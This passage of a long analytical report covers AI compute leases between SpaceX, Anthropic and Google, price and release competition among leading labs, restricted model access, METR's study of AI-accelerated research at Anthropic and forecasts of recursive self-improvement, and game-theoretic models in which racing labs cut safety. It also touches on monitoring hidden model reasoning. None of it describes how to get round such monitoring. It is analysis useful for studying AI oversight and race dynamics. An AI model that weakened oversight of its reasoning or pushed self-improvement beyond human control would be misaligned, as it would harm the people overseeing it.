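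Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. The arrangement also helped SpaceX with its regulator. US companies generally have to publish any contract that their business substantially depends on, and the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX how it had considered whether to publish this one. SpaceX answered that it did not depend on Anthropic, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and frontier compute was so scarce that it could easily rent the chips to someone else or use them for its own models. That argument is weaker now that the fixed periods are longer and the rent is two and a half times as high.

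### Why published totals differ

News reports have valued this lease at between $45 billion and $120.5 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) multiplied the original rent by three years. In September, Reuters reported a maximum of $84.5 billion from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, according to 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. The companies kept amending their agreements until October, which probably explains the further rise to $120.5 billion. All three figures assume that neither side gives notice to end the lease.

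Estimates of Anthropic's total compute commitments vary even more, because the October filing left the total blank and reporters had to add up the parts. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) added $417 billion of agreements to $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, published the same day, Kahn (2026) counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including leased chips.

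On November 2, Anthropic filled in a previously blank figure for its compute commitments, putting them at $895.4 billion. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half by the end of 2030. Some of it may never fall due, because about $213.8 billion of the commitments in the November 2 version were ones that Anthropic could still terminate or that depended on suppliers meeting conditions such as finding financing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026).

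### Google's lease and the price of a chip

On June 5, SpaceX disclosed a second lease. Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, and could cancel if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by September 30, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, traces the terms to a supplement to SpaceX's prospectus, which SpaceX filed on the day it signed the agreement. A later article in the same series takes the capacity, about 110,000 GPUs, from that supplement. These figures give a price per chip:

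$920 million ÷ 110,000 GPUs ≈ $8,400 per GPU per month

$8,400 ÷ 730 hours ≈ $11.50 per GPU per hour

On the June terms, Anthropic paid about $3,800 a month for each of its 325,000 GPUs, or $5.30 an hour, less than half what Google paid. The chips may explain much of the difference. Many of the processors in Colossus 1 are H100s and H200s, which are older and slower than its GB200s, and Google may be getting newer machines. Anthropic also rented three times as many chips as Google and signed a month earlier.

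Google's rent is high compared with the cost of owning the equipment. The estimated price of OpenAI's Abilene system is roughly $90,000 to $110,000 per chip. Rent of $8,400 per chip a month would add up to that in 11 to 13 months. Google designs its own AI chips and runs one of the largest cloud businesses in the world, so it could build more capacity itself, but it is paying to get capacity sooner.

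The reported total of $30 billion is the full rate multiplied by 33 months. Cape Fear Advisors argues that the contract commits Google to less. SpaceX has since told investors that its cloud contracts typically run for three years and that either party can end them on 90 days' notice. If the Google lease follows that pattern, $30 billion is a maximum too.

### What each side could lose

In the third quarter, SpaceX got 34.5% of its revenue, or $5.03 billion, from its largest tenant, which it calls only "Customer B". Bloomberg reported in October that Customer B is Anthropic. Its payments made up about two-thirds of the $7.6 billion that SpaceX earned from AI in the quarter. At the full rate, the rent comes to $9.3 billion a quarter, which would be about half of SpaceX's revenue if its other revenue stayed the same.

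If Anthropic gave notice, SpaceX would still have the chips and, as it told the regulator, could find a new customer easily enough in today's market. But Anthropic is most likely to leave when its own demand falls or cheaper capacity becomes available. Other labs may need fewer chips at the same time, in which case SpaceX would have to accept a lower rent.

A termination notice from SpaceX would be a more immediate problem for Anthropic. At full delivery, Anthropic's rent to SpaceX would be $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as the $9.9 billion it spent on all compute and infrastructure between July and September. If SpaceX gave notice in January, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace one of the two agreements, far less time than it takes to build a data center. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable capacity is due after September 2027. In the meantime, Anthropic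 might have to restrict the use of Claude or take chips away from research. Its software can move work between several makers' chips, but this would help only if another supplier had chips to spare.

Anthropic also has a reason to leave. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. Anthropic does not name the supplier, but the sum matches what Customer B paid SpaceX. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the previous quarter. Rijo reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, a change the company attributed mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation program. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would give up the SpaceX lease first, since it is expensive and easy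 to cancel.

Flexibility has some value to Anthropic, though. Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's customers pay by use and can leave with little or no notice. If demand for Claude fell sharply, Anthropic could stop paying SpaceX within months, while its minimum payments to other suppliers would continue for years.

Musk wrote in May that SpaceX could also reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg found no such clause in the announcement, and it is unclear whether the contract contains one. SpaceX would have little need for the clause once the fixed periods end, because it can then give notice for any reason. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years and said the risk was that Musk would change his mind.

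SpaceX also has to choose between renting out its chips and using them to train its own models. Training a new Grok on 100,000 GPUs for three months would cost it $2.5 billion in lost income if it could rent those chips out at Google's price, or about $1.2 billion at the price Anthropic paid in June. A new Grok might earn more than that, but it might also fall behind Claude within weeks, as earlier versions have. The choice will be easier if SpaceX adds as much capacity in 2027 as it plans to. If construction is late and Grok 5 needs more chips, SpaceX's research staff and its tenants will want the same machines.

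### Suppliers that own part of the lab

The largest cloud companies supply Anthropic on quite different terms. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it uses none of the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes when Anthropic can leave. The last column, from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), gives each deal's yearly value as a share of the supplier's revenue.

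| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave | Share of supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | 63% |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by the supplier | 4% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by the supplier | 1.5% |
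| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered | 2% |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft could all lose Anthropic's business without much harm to their revenue, but they also own shares in the company. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock under an agreement from March 2026 and has offered up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions. Amazon bought about $5 billion under an April agreement and will provide up to another $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Much of the money these investors put in comes back to them as payment for computing.

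Amazon now values its whole position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's compute, it would damage one of its most valuable assets. If SpaceX did the same, it would lose rent from a customer it may be able to replace.

Their shares do not give these suppliers control of Anthropic. Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own cap. Strategic partners mainly hold stock without voting rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the company goes public, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the directors.

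Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors about other kinds of influence its suppliers have. Amazon, Google and Microsoft need compute for their own AI products and might serve those first. They may also learn from Anthropic's orders how its business is doing and use that to compete with it. To depend on them less, Anthropic has started Anthropic Direct, a program in which it leases chips in dedicated data centers run by partners. It will still own little. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

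Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and was for years its only cloud supplier. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right to match other suppliers' offers. OpenAI needed more computing power than a single supplier could provide, and it had enough bargaining power to change the terms.

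### Whether partnerships let new labs in

Anthropic is the best evidence that a new developer can catch up by renting computing power from rivals. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 without any data centers. It took investment from Google and Amazon in 2023, rented their machines, and now has the top model on the main public rankings. But the computer system needed to train a frontier model now costs several times what it did in 2024.

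Thinking Machines is one of the startups trying. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025. That July it raised $2 billion from investors including Nvidia, at a valuation of $12 billion. In March 2026 Nvidia invested again, and the companies announced that Thinking Machines would install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation chips, starting in early 2027. That is as much power as the Abilene site uses. A system of that size would cost roughly 20 times what the startup raised in 2025, so it will need far more money or suppliers willing to wait for payment.

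Its models are respectable but well behind the frontier. Inkling 2 Small scores less than half as much as Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, although a small model is not meant to compete with the largest ones. This result is also little evidence of what the Nvidia partnership will achieve, because the new chips are not due until 2027.

Safe Superintelligence is even harder to judge. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with two colleagues in June 2024, and the company had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. That month Google agreed to supply it with TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and Google's parent company reportedly also invested. Neither company disclosed how much computing power the deal covered. Safe Superintelligence said from the start that it would not sell any products until it had built a safe superintelligence, and it was not among the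 seven labs that Artificial Analysis ranked in September 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Google's chips have brought it near the frontier.

Both startups have founders who had already led research at OpenAI. A less famous team would find it much harder to raise billions before it had a product. Even $2 billion would rent only 10,000 GPUs for about two years at the rate Google pays SpaceX, with nothing left for salaries. In June, Anthropic was renting more than 30 times as many from SpaceX alone. SpaceX does rent to at least one young lab, Reflection AI, so newcomers have access to this market, but they get only a small part of it.

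### Wider access or more concentration

Leases can give more developers access to the frontier in two ways. A lab with customers but no data centers can grow as fast as it can find machines to rent, as Anthropic has. The rent also helps fund the owner's attempts to catch up. Claude's customers are indirectly helping to pay for future versions of Grok, because Anthropic will pay SpaceX $37 billion a year at the full rate, about the price of one Abilene-sized system.

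In the short run, however, the SpaceX leases have moved compute from a challenger to two leading labs. Colossus 1, which used to train models meant to overtake Claude, now mostly runs Claude. A company that rents out chips will usually prefer a tenant that can pay billions a month, and few companies other than the leading labs can. The smaller suppliers depend on the same few customers. The yearly value of Anthropic's contract with Nscale, a data-center company, is about 23 times Nscale's revenue. In October Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped funding companies whose only substantial revenue comes from AI data centers. SpaceX competes with those companies, so he has an interest in saying this, but if he is right, more of the market will go to suppliers with other businesses, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX itself.

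Competition authorities have worried about this for several years. In July 2024, the American, British and European authorities warned in a joint statement that a few companies could control chips, computing power and other things that AI developers need, and could use partnerships to steer the market in their favor. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same handful of large technology companies.

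The US Federal Trade Commission examined three of the partnerships in detail: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that such deals could limit other developers' access to compute and talent, make it harder to switch suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. The staff did not conclude that any of the three deals was illegal.

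Britain's competition authority reviewed the same partnerships as possible mergers and blocked none of them. Amazon's deal with Anthropic was too small to qualify under British law at the time. The authority found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control.

The US Justice Department went furthest. In November 2024, as part of its case against Google's search monopoly, it asked a court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's support would weaken it as a competitor. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Investment from a dominant company can thus keep one of its strongest competitors in business, which makes it hard for regulators to decide which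 partnerships to stop.

So far, rented compute has helped labs that already had customers and rich backers more than it has helped new ones. Anthropic reached the frontier without owning its machines, but it started when they were much cheaper. Merger rules also fit the newest kind of deal poorly, because they mostly depend on who owns or influences a company, and a supplier like SpaceX can provide a large part of a rival's computing power without holding any of its shares.

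## How the leading labs respond: prices, release speed, restricted access and AI-run research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed only months ahead of their challengers, and many customers can switch models by changing a setting. During 2026 the three labs cut prices, released models more often, limited who could use some of the strongest ones and handed more of their research to AI agents.

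### Prices in 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models from $15 to $5 per million input tokens and from $75 to $25 per million output tokens, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*. Prices then rose for a while. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, twice the price of its previous line, according to Acta Verum's *Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8 vs GPT-5.5 vs Gemini Pro* (2026). Anthropic kept the same list price for Opus 4.7, but a task cost 30% to 40% more than with Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. Claude Fable 5 launched in June at twice the price of Opus.

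The cuts came between July and November. The table draws mainly on a timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, by the data scientist Woolf (2026). Each entry gives the price per million tokens of input, output and recently processed input. The last column shows how much an agent's token costs would fall if it read 100 tokens for each one it wrote and all of its input qualified for the discount on recently processed input. Artificial Analysis found roughly that ratio for Fable 5.2.

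| Model line | Starting price | Reduced price | Fall in an agent's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable (Anthropic) | $10 / $50 / $1.00 (June 9) | $8 / $40 / $0.16 (November 9) | 63% |
| Opus (Anthropic) | $5 / $25 / $0.50 (July 24) | $4 / $20 / $0.20 (September 22) | 47% |
| Astra (OpenAI) | $10 / $50 / $1.00 (September 3) | $8 / $40 / $0.40 (November 17) | 47% |
| Sol (OpenAI) | $5 / $30 / $0.50 (June 26) | $2 / $10 / $0.10 (September 29) | 75% |
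| Luna (OpenAI) | $1 / $6 / $0.10 (June 26) | $0.10 / $0.50 / $0.01 (September 22) | 91% |

Much of the change comes from the price of recently processed input. On September 1, Anthropic cut this price by 75% for Fable 5.1 and left the others alone. Woolf estimates that the cut made the model 70% to 75% cheaper for agents. With the ratio used in the table, the saving is only half, because output still costs the same.

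The cost per task has fallen less consistently. Anthropic says typical work costs 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, partly because the new model uses fewer tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) finds that the saving holds at the default effort setting, but that the new model costs more than the old one at maximum effort. Fable 5.2 also cost twice as much per task as Fable 5.1 at the highest setting, despite its lower prices. At Vercel, which routes requests to many models, the average price per token in October was 43% of April's, but customers' total spending had risen.

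Google has put pressure on Anthropic in coding, where Claude is strongest. Gemini 4 Neon matches Fable 5.2 as a coding agent for less than half the cost per task. It also scores slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google introduced three weeks earlier, and costs about 17% less per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

### Whether the cuts follow rivals or costs

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are passing on efficiency savings. OpenAI gives figures in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that run a model on its chips, which helped make Sol 20% cheaper to serve. Sol also ran experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate, together they reduce the cost of serving Sol by about 30%.

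In the same July 30 post, OpenAI announced that it was cutting the price of Luna, its cheapest model, by 80% and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%, while leaving Sol's price unchanged. OpenAI also credits years of earlier work, so Luna's costs may have fallen by more than 30%. But lower costs alone don't explain why OpenAI didn't cut the price of Sol, the model with the documented savings.

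Competition explains the pattern better. Since April, DeepSeek had been selling V4 Flash, a small open-weight model, for $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, far below Luna's price. Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have lost to another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from Chinese open-weight models. The cut came three weeks after launch, and Axios notes that price cuts often come months after one.

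Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have priced their more expensive models mostly in response to each other. On September 22, both announced cheaper models within hours of each other. Anthropic priced recently processed input for Opus 5.5 at 5% of the normal input price. A week later, OpenAI halved its own price for such input with GPT-6.1 Sol, also to 5%.

The timing of the price cuts is weak evidence that competition caused them. SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Anthropic released four strong models between July 8 and August 12, so almost any price cut that summer would have followed a rival's launch by less than three weeks. The differences between models are better evidence. Labs could afford the cuts because their costs were falling, and competition probably determined which customers got them.

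A lab that cuts prices keeps customers and weakens challengers that compete on price. Grok 4.5's launch price of $2 and $6 was far below the prices of comparable American models in July. By the end of September, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 and $10. But the open-weight developers have kept their price advantage at the low end. A version of V4 Flash dated July 31 scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index then in use for about $0.03 a task, while the models that beat it cost between $0.40 and $3, according to Willison.

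In *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said the price war is reducing both labs' ability to profit from their models. Kharazian thinks investors who expect better models to sell for ever higher prices may be disappointed, because most technology doesn't reach the market that way. The price war comes at an awkward time for both labs, which need to convince investors before they sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic.

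### Release speed

Google released four models in seven weeks, including Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, Carbon on October 28 and Neon on November 18. Google's best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 50 to 61 in the last three of those weeks.

Anthropic has also been releasing models faster. It released seven in 2025, and eight in the five months from June 9 to November 9, 2026, not counting the Mythos models offered only to selected customers. But most of the additional releases were cheaper models. The intervals between new versions of its most capable lines have changed much less.

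| Lab | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4 to 4.1: 75 days; Opus 4.1 to 4.5: 111 days | Fable 5 to 5.1: 84 days; Fable 5.1 to 5.2: 69 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to 5.1: 97 days; GPT-5.1 to 5.2: 29 days | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra: 69 days; GPT-6 Astra to 6.2 Astra: 75 days |

The average interval fell from 93 days to about 77 at Anthropic and rose from 63 to 72 at OpenAI. Two intervals per lab in each year are too few to establish a trend, and they don't measure how much each version improved. Still, a count of all releases seems to exaggerate how much faster the strongest models are arriving.

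Rivals' launches now often fall close together. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about a week after Opus 4.7, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*. GPT-6 Astra followed Fable 5.1 by two days. Training a model takes months, so neither lab could have built these models in response to the other's launch. But a lab can move a launch date or change a price at short notice, and it has reason to when a rival is about to attract its customers' attention.

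A quick launch can go wrong. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol, which Woolf calls a dud, after seven days. Its replacement, GPT-6.1 Sol, came close to the larger Astra model in tests by Artificial Analysis. Customers who had spent that week testing GPT-6 Sol and adapting their software to it had to start again. OpenAI might have avoided this by waiting.

The labs have kept up this pace while calling for a slowdown. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, urged AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. In mid-September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a plan for a coordinated slowdown, which OpenAI's Sam Altman supported, but both companies released new models within about ten days.

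Nolan describes the September 22 releases as outside the frontier because they were not a major step up in capability. That description fits GPT-6 Sol better than Opus 5.5, which ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index as soon as it was released. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it "the new leading model". The company says outside evaluators tested it before release and that it has the safeguards developed for Anthropic's most capable models. Without a coordinated slowdown, a lab that waited would risk losing customers to those that didn't.

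### Restricted access

Leading labs don't sell every model to everyone. Some restrictions are meant to stop misuse, some protect the lab's business, and some do both. Who asked for a restriction, what it covers and what the lab gives up can help show its purpose.

Safety was the main reason for the limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June. According to a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI first offered the model only to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the model as the company's most capable for cybersecurity. On one test of hacking ability, it was competitive with Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI released the model more widely about two weeks later. It lost sales during the delay, which would have given it little protection against distillation.

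Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, was unavailable for a time in June. It led the Artificial Analysis (2026) index by four points when the index was updated on June 16, but the best model customers could use was Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Debuts Claude Opus 5* mentions a brief federal ban on Fable 5 over safety vulnerabilities. It also reports that Anthropic deliberately left offensive hacking out of Opus 5's training. That choice may have lost Anthropic some sales to security companies.

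Anthropic also limits who can use its Mythos 5 model, but charges the same prices for it as for Fable 5. A company that restricted supply to earn more would normally charge more. Limited access could still have commercial benefits, since rivals without access can't distill the model.

The labs' terms of service are more clearly commercial. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' output to train competing models. A rule aimed only at safety could be limited to dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing biological weapons, but these terms also bar a rival from training a harmless competing assistant. OpenAI's threat to cut off Cursor after SpaceX bought it was based partly on this kind of commercial concern.

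When OpenAI introduced the reasoning model o1, it decided to show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Its reasons included the user experience, the option of monitoring the hidden reasoning, and competitive advantage. Rivals could have used the full text for distillation. But without it, customers can't check how the model reached its conclusion.

Other measures try to catch distillation as it happens. Anthropic looks for traffic patterns that suggest someone is collecting training data, shares technical signs of such campaigns with other labs and checks some types of account more carefully. It is hard to tell how well this works, because Anthropic reported far more distillation exchanges in September than in February, which could mean that distillation had grown or that Anthropic had become better at finding it. Stricter checks also burden honest customers,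 and a system that looks for many similar requests will sometimes flag a company testing its own product.

Restricting access can be expensive. In September 2025 Anthropic, citing national security, stopped selling to companies that are majority-owned by Chinese interests, wherever they operate. It has said that cutting off customers linked to China's Communist Party cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. The rule also gives Anthropic some commercial protection, because it keeps Claude away from some of the company's strongest challengers.

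The strictest way to restrict access to a model is to keep it inside the company. The lab earns nothing from the model directly, but its researchers can use it to improve the next one or to train smaller models for sale. Outsiders can rarely tell why a lab has kept a model back. It may be unfinished, too expensive to serve or more valuable as a research tool. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also reportedly worry that their strongest unreleased models are unsafe to sell.

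### How much AI is speeding up research

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October studying research at Anthropic. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined employee surveys, performance data for released and unreleased models, and records of training compute and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

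METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, though factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. The drop could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, in which case the doubling applies only to Anthropic and the frontier as a whole has accelerated less.

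Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the redacted details would help a competitor, hiding them protects Anthropic's lead and may also slow the race. But it leaves governments and the public with less evidence. METR also wrote, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. It agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

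OpenAI instead measured how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. These figures are estimates. Because researchers choose which tasks to give agents, some of the improvement could come from people learning what agents do well.

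AI help with research uses a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. Over 230 working days, the median comes to about $550,000 a year, well above the roughly $350,000 that an early-career researcher at OpenAI earns. OpenAI's real cost is lower because it doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but the chips that run these agents can't serve paying customers at the same time.

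### Whether faster research widens the lead

Efficient training, distillation and open-weight models have kept challengers within months of the frontier. AI-run research could undo some of that progress, because the leading labs have the strongest research agents, use them before anyone else and have the most compute to run them. A challenger that rents these agents pays list prices and sends details of its research to a rival. It may also break the rival's terms of service if it uses the output to build a competing model.

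The table shows how the gap between the leader and a challenger depends on the challenger's own speed. Suppose the challenger starts seven months behind, the average lag of Chinese models on Epoch AI's index, and the leader doubles its pace of improvement for a year. The gap is measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| Challenger's pace during the year | Gap after a year | Time the challenger then needs to reach the leader's current level |
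|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 months | 19 months |
| 1.5 times the old pace | 13 months | 9 months |
| Doubles after four months | 11 months | 5.5 months |
| Doubles immediately | 7 months | 3.5 months |

If only the leader speeds up, it pulls further ahead. If both double their pace, the gap in capability stays the same, but the challenger needs half as long to reach the leader's current level. The leader would then have fewer months to test a new model before a rival matches it.

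Challengers will probably get much of the same help after a delay. The research abilities of models that anyone can buy are improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. A challenger can also run an open-weight model on its own chips, without telling a competitor what it is working on. Since January, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average. This corresponds to the third row if the leading labs' internal models are no further ahead than their released ones. If they are further ahead, the delay is longer.

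The parts of research that agents can't yet do will also limit the speed-up. If half of a researcher's time goes to writing code and AI makes that part ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55% as long, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results would still take as long as before.

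Observers disagree about how close these limits are. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues from the same findings that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such forecasts with data from work inside the labs. Benchmark trends imply that AI systems can complete, with 80% success, tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google did.

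Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that agents will soon run whole projects by themselves. It is weaker evidence against the speed-up METR measured, because an agent that monitors a training run overnight saves a researcher time even if it can't design the next model.

Public rankings don't yet show whether the lead is growing. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 12 points in late October to 19 in early November, but that change comes from a single release, Fable 5.2.

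## Does another competitor make every lab less careful?

The competition that leads a lab to cut prices or bring a launch forward could also lead it to spend less on safety. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied this with mathematical models of a race. In the best-known one, each additional competitor makes all the others take more risks. Later models often give the same result, but some give the opposite one, depending mainly on how much the winner gains and who bears the losses from an accident.

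### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

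A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and m. Ability mostly decides the race when m is large, but a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions when m is small.

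Suppose all the teams choose the same s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its score would rise by ε, so it would win the races it would otherwise have lost by less than ε. The probability of such a narrow loss is ε/m, however many rivals there are. On average the team gets s if it wins and s(1 − e) if a rival does, so winning is worth an extra se. The expected gain is ε × se/m.

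The cost is the added danger in the races the team would have won anyway. It wins one race in n, so the cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

se/m = 1/n, so s = m/(ne)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams take every precaution if m is at least ne. With m = e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 80%. When there are more rivals, a team still gains the same amount by cutting corners but is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what would happen if it did.

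In the two-team race, each team has an incentive to reduce safety. If both chose complete safety (1), each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. But a team that lowered its safety to 0.9 would win 59.5% of the time and expect about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, and both end up at 0.5, where each expects only 0.25. Neither gains by going lower, because a team that dropped to 0.4 while its rival stayed at 0.5 would again win 59.5% of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.24.

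### Enmity and information

Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model and usually reduces it. If e falls from 1 to 0.5 in the example, teams in a two-team race choose complete safety, while teams in a five-team race choose a safety level of 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the risk of disaster at e = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

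| What each team knows | Two teams, m = 1 | Five teams, m = 1 | Two teams, m = 4 | Five teams, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own ability takes risks if it is weak, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. But a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is rare when abilities vary widely. If every team knows everyone's ability, the leader takes risks whenever the second-best team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

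The original paper includes an exception to the rule that more competitors mean more danger. Extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own ability. With m = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

### Lead time

A common argument is that a lead gives a lab time for extra safety work. A lab six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to six months on this work and still be first. If a challenger narrows the gap to two months, the lab has only two months to spare.

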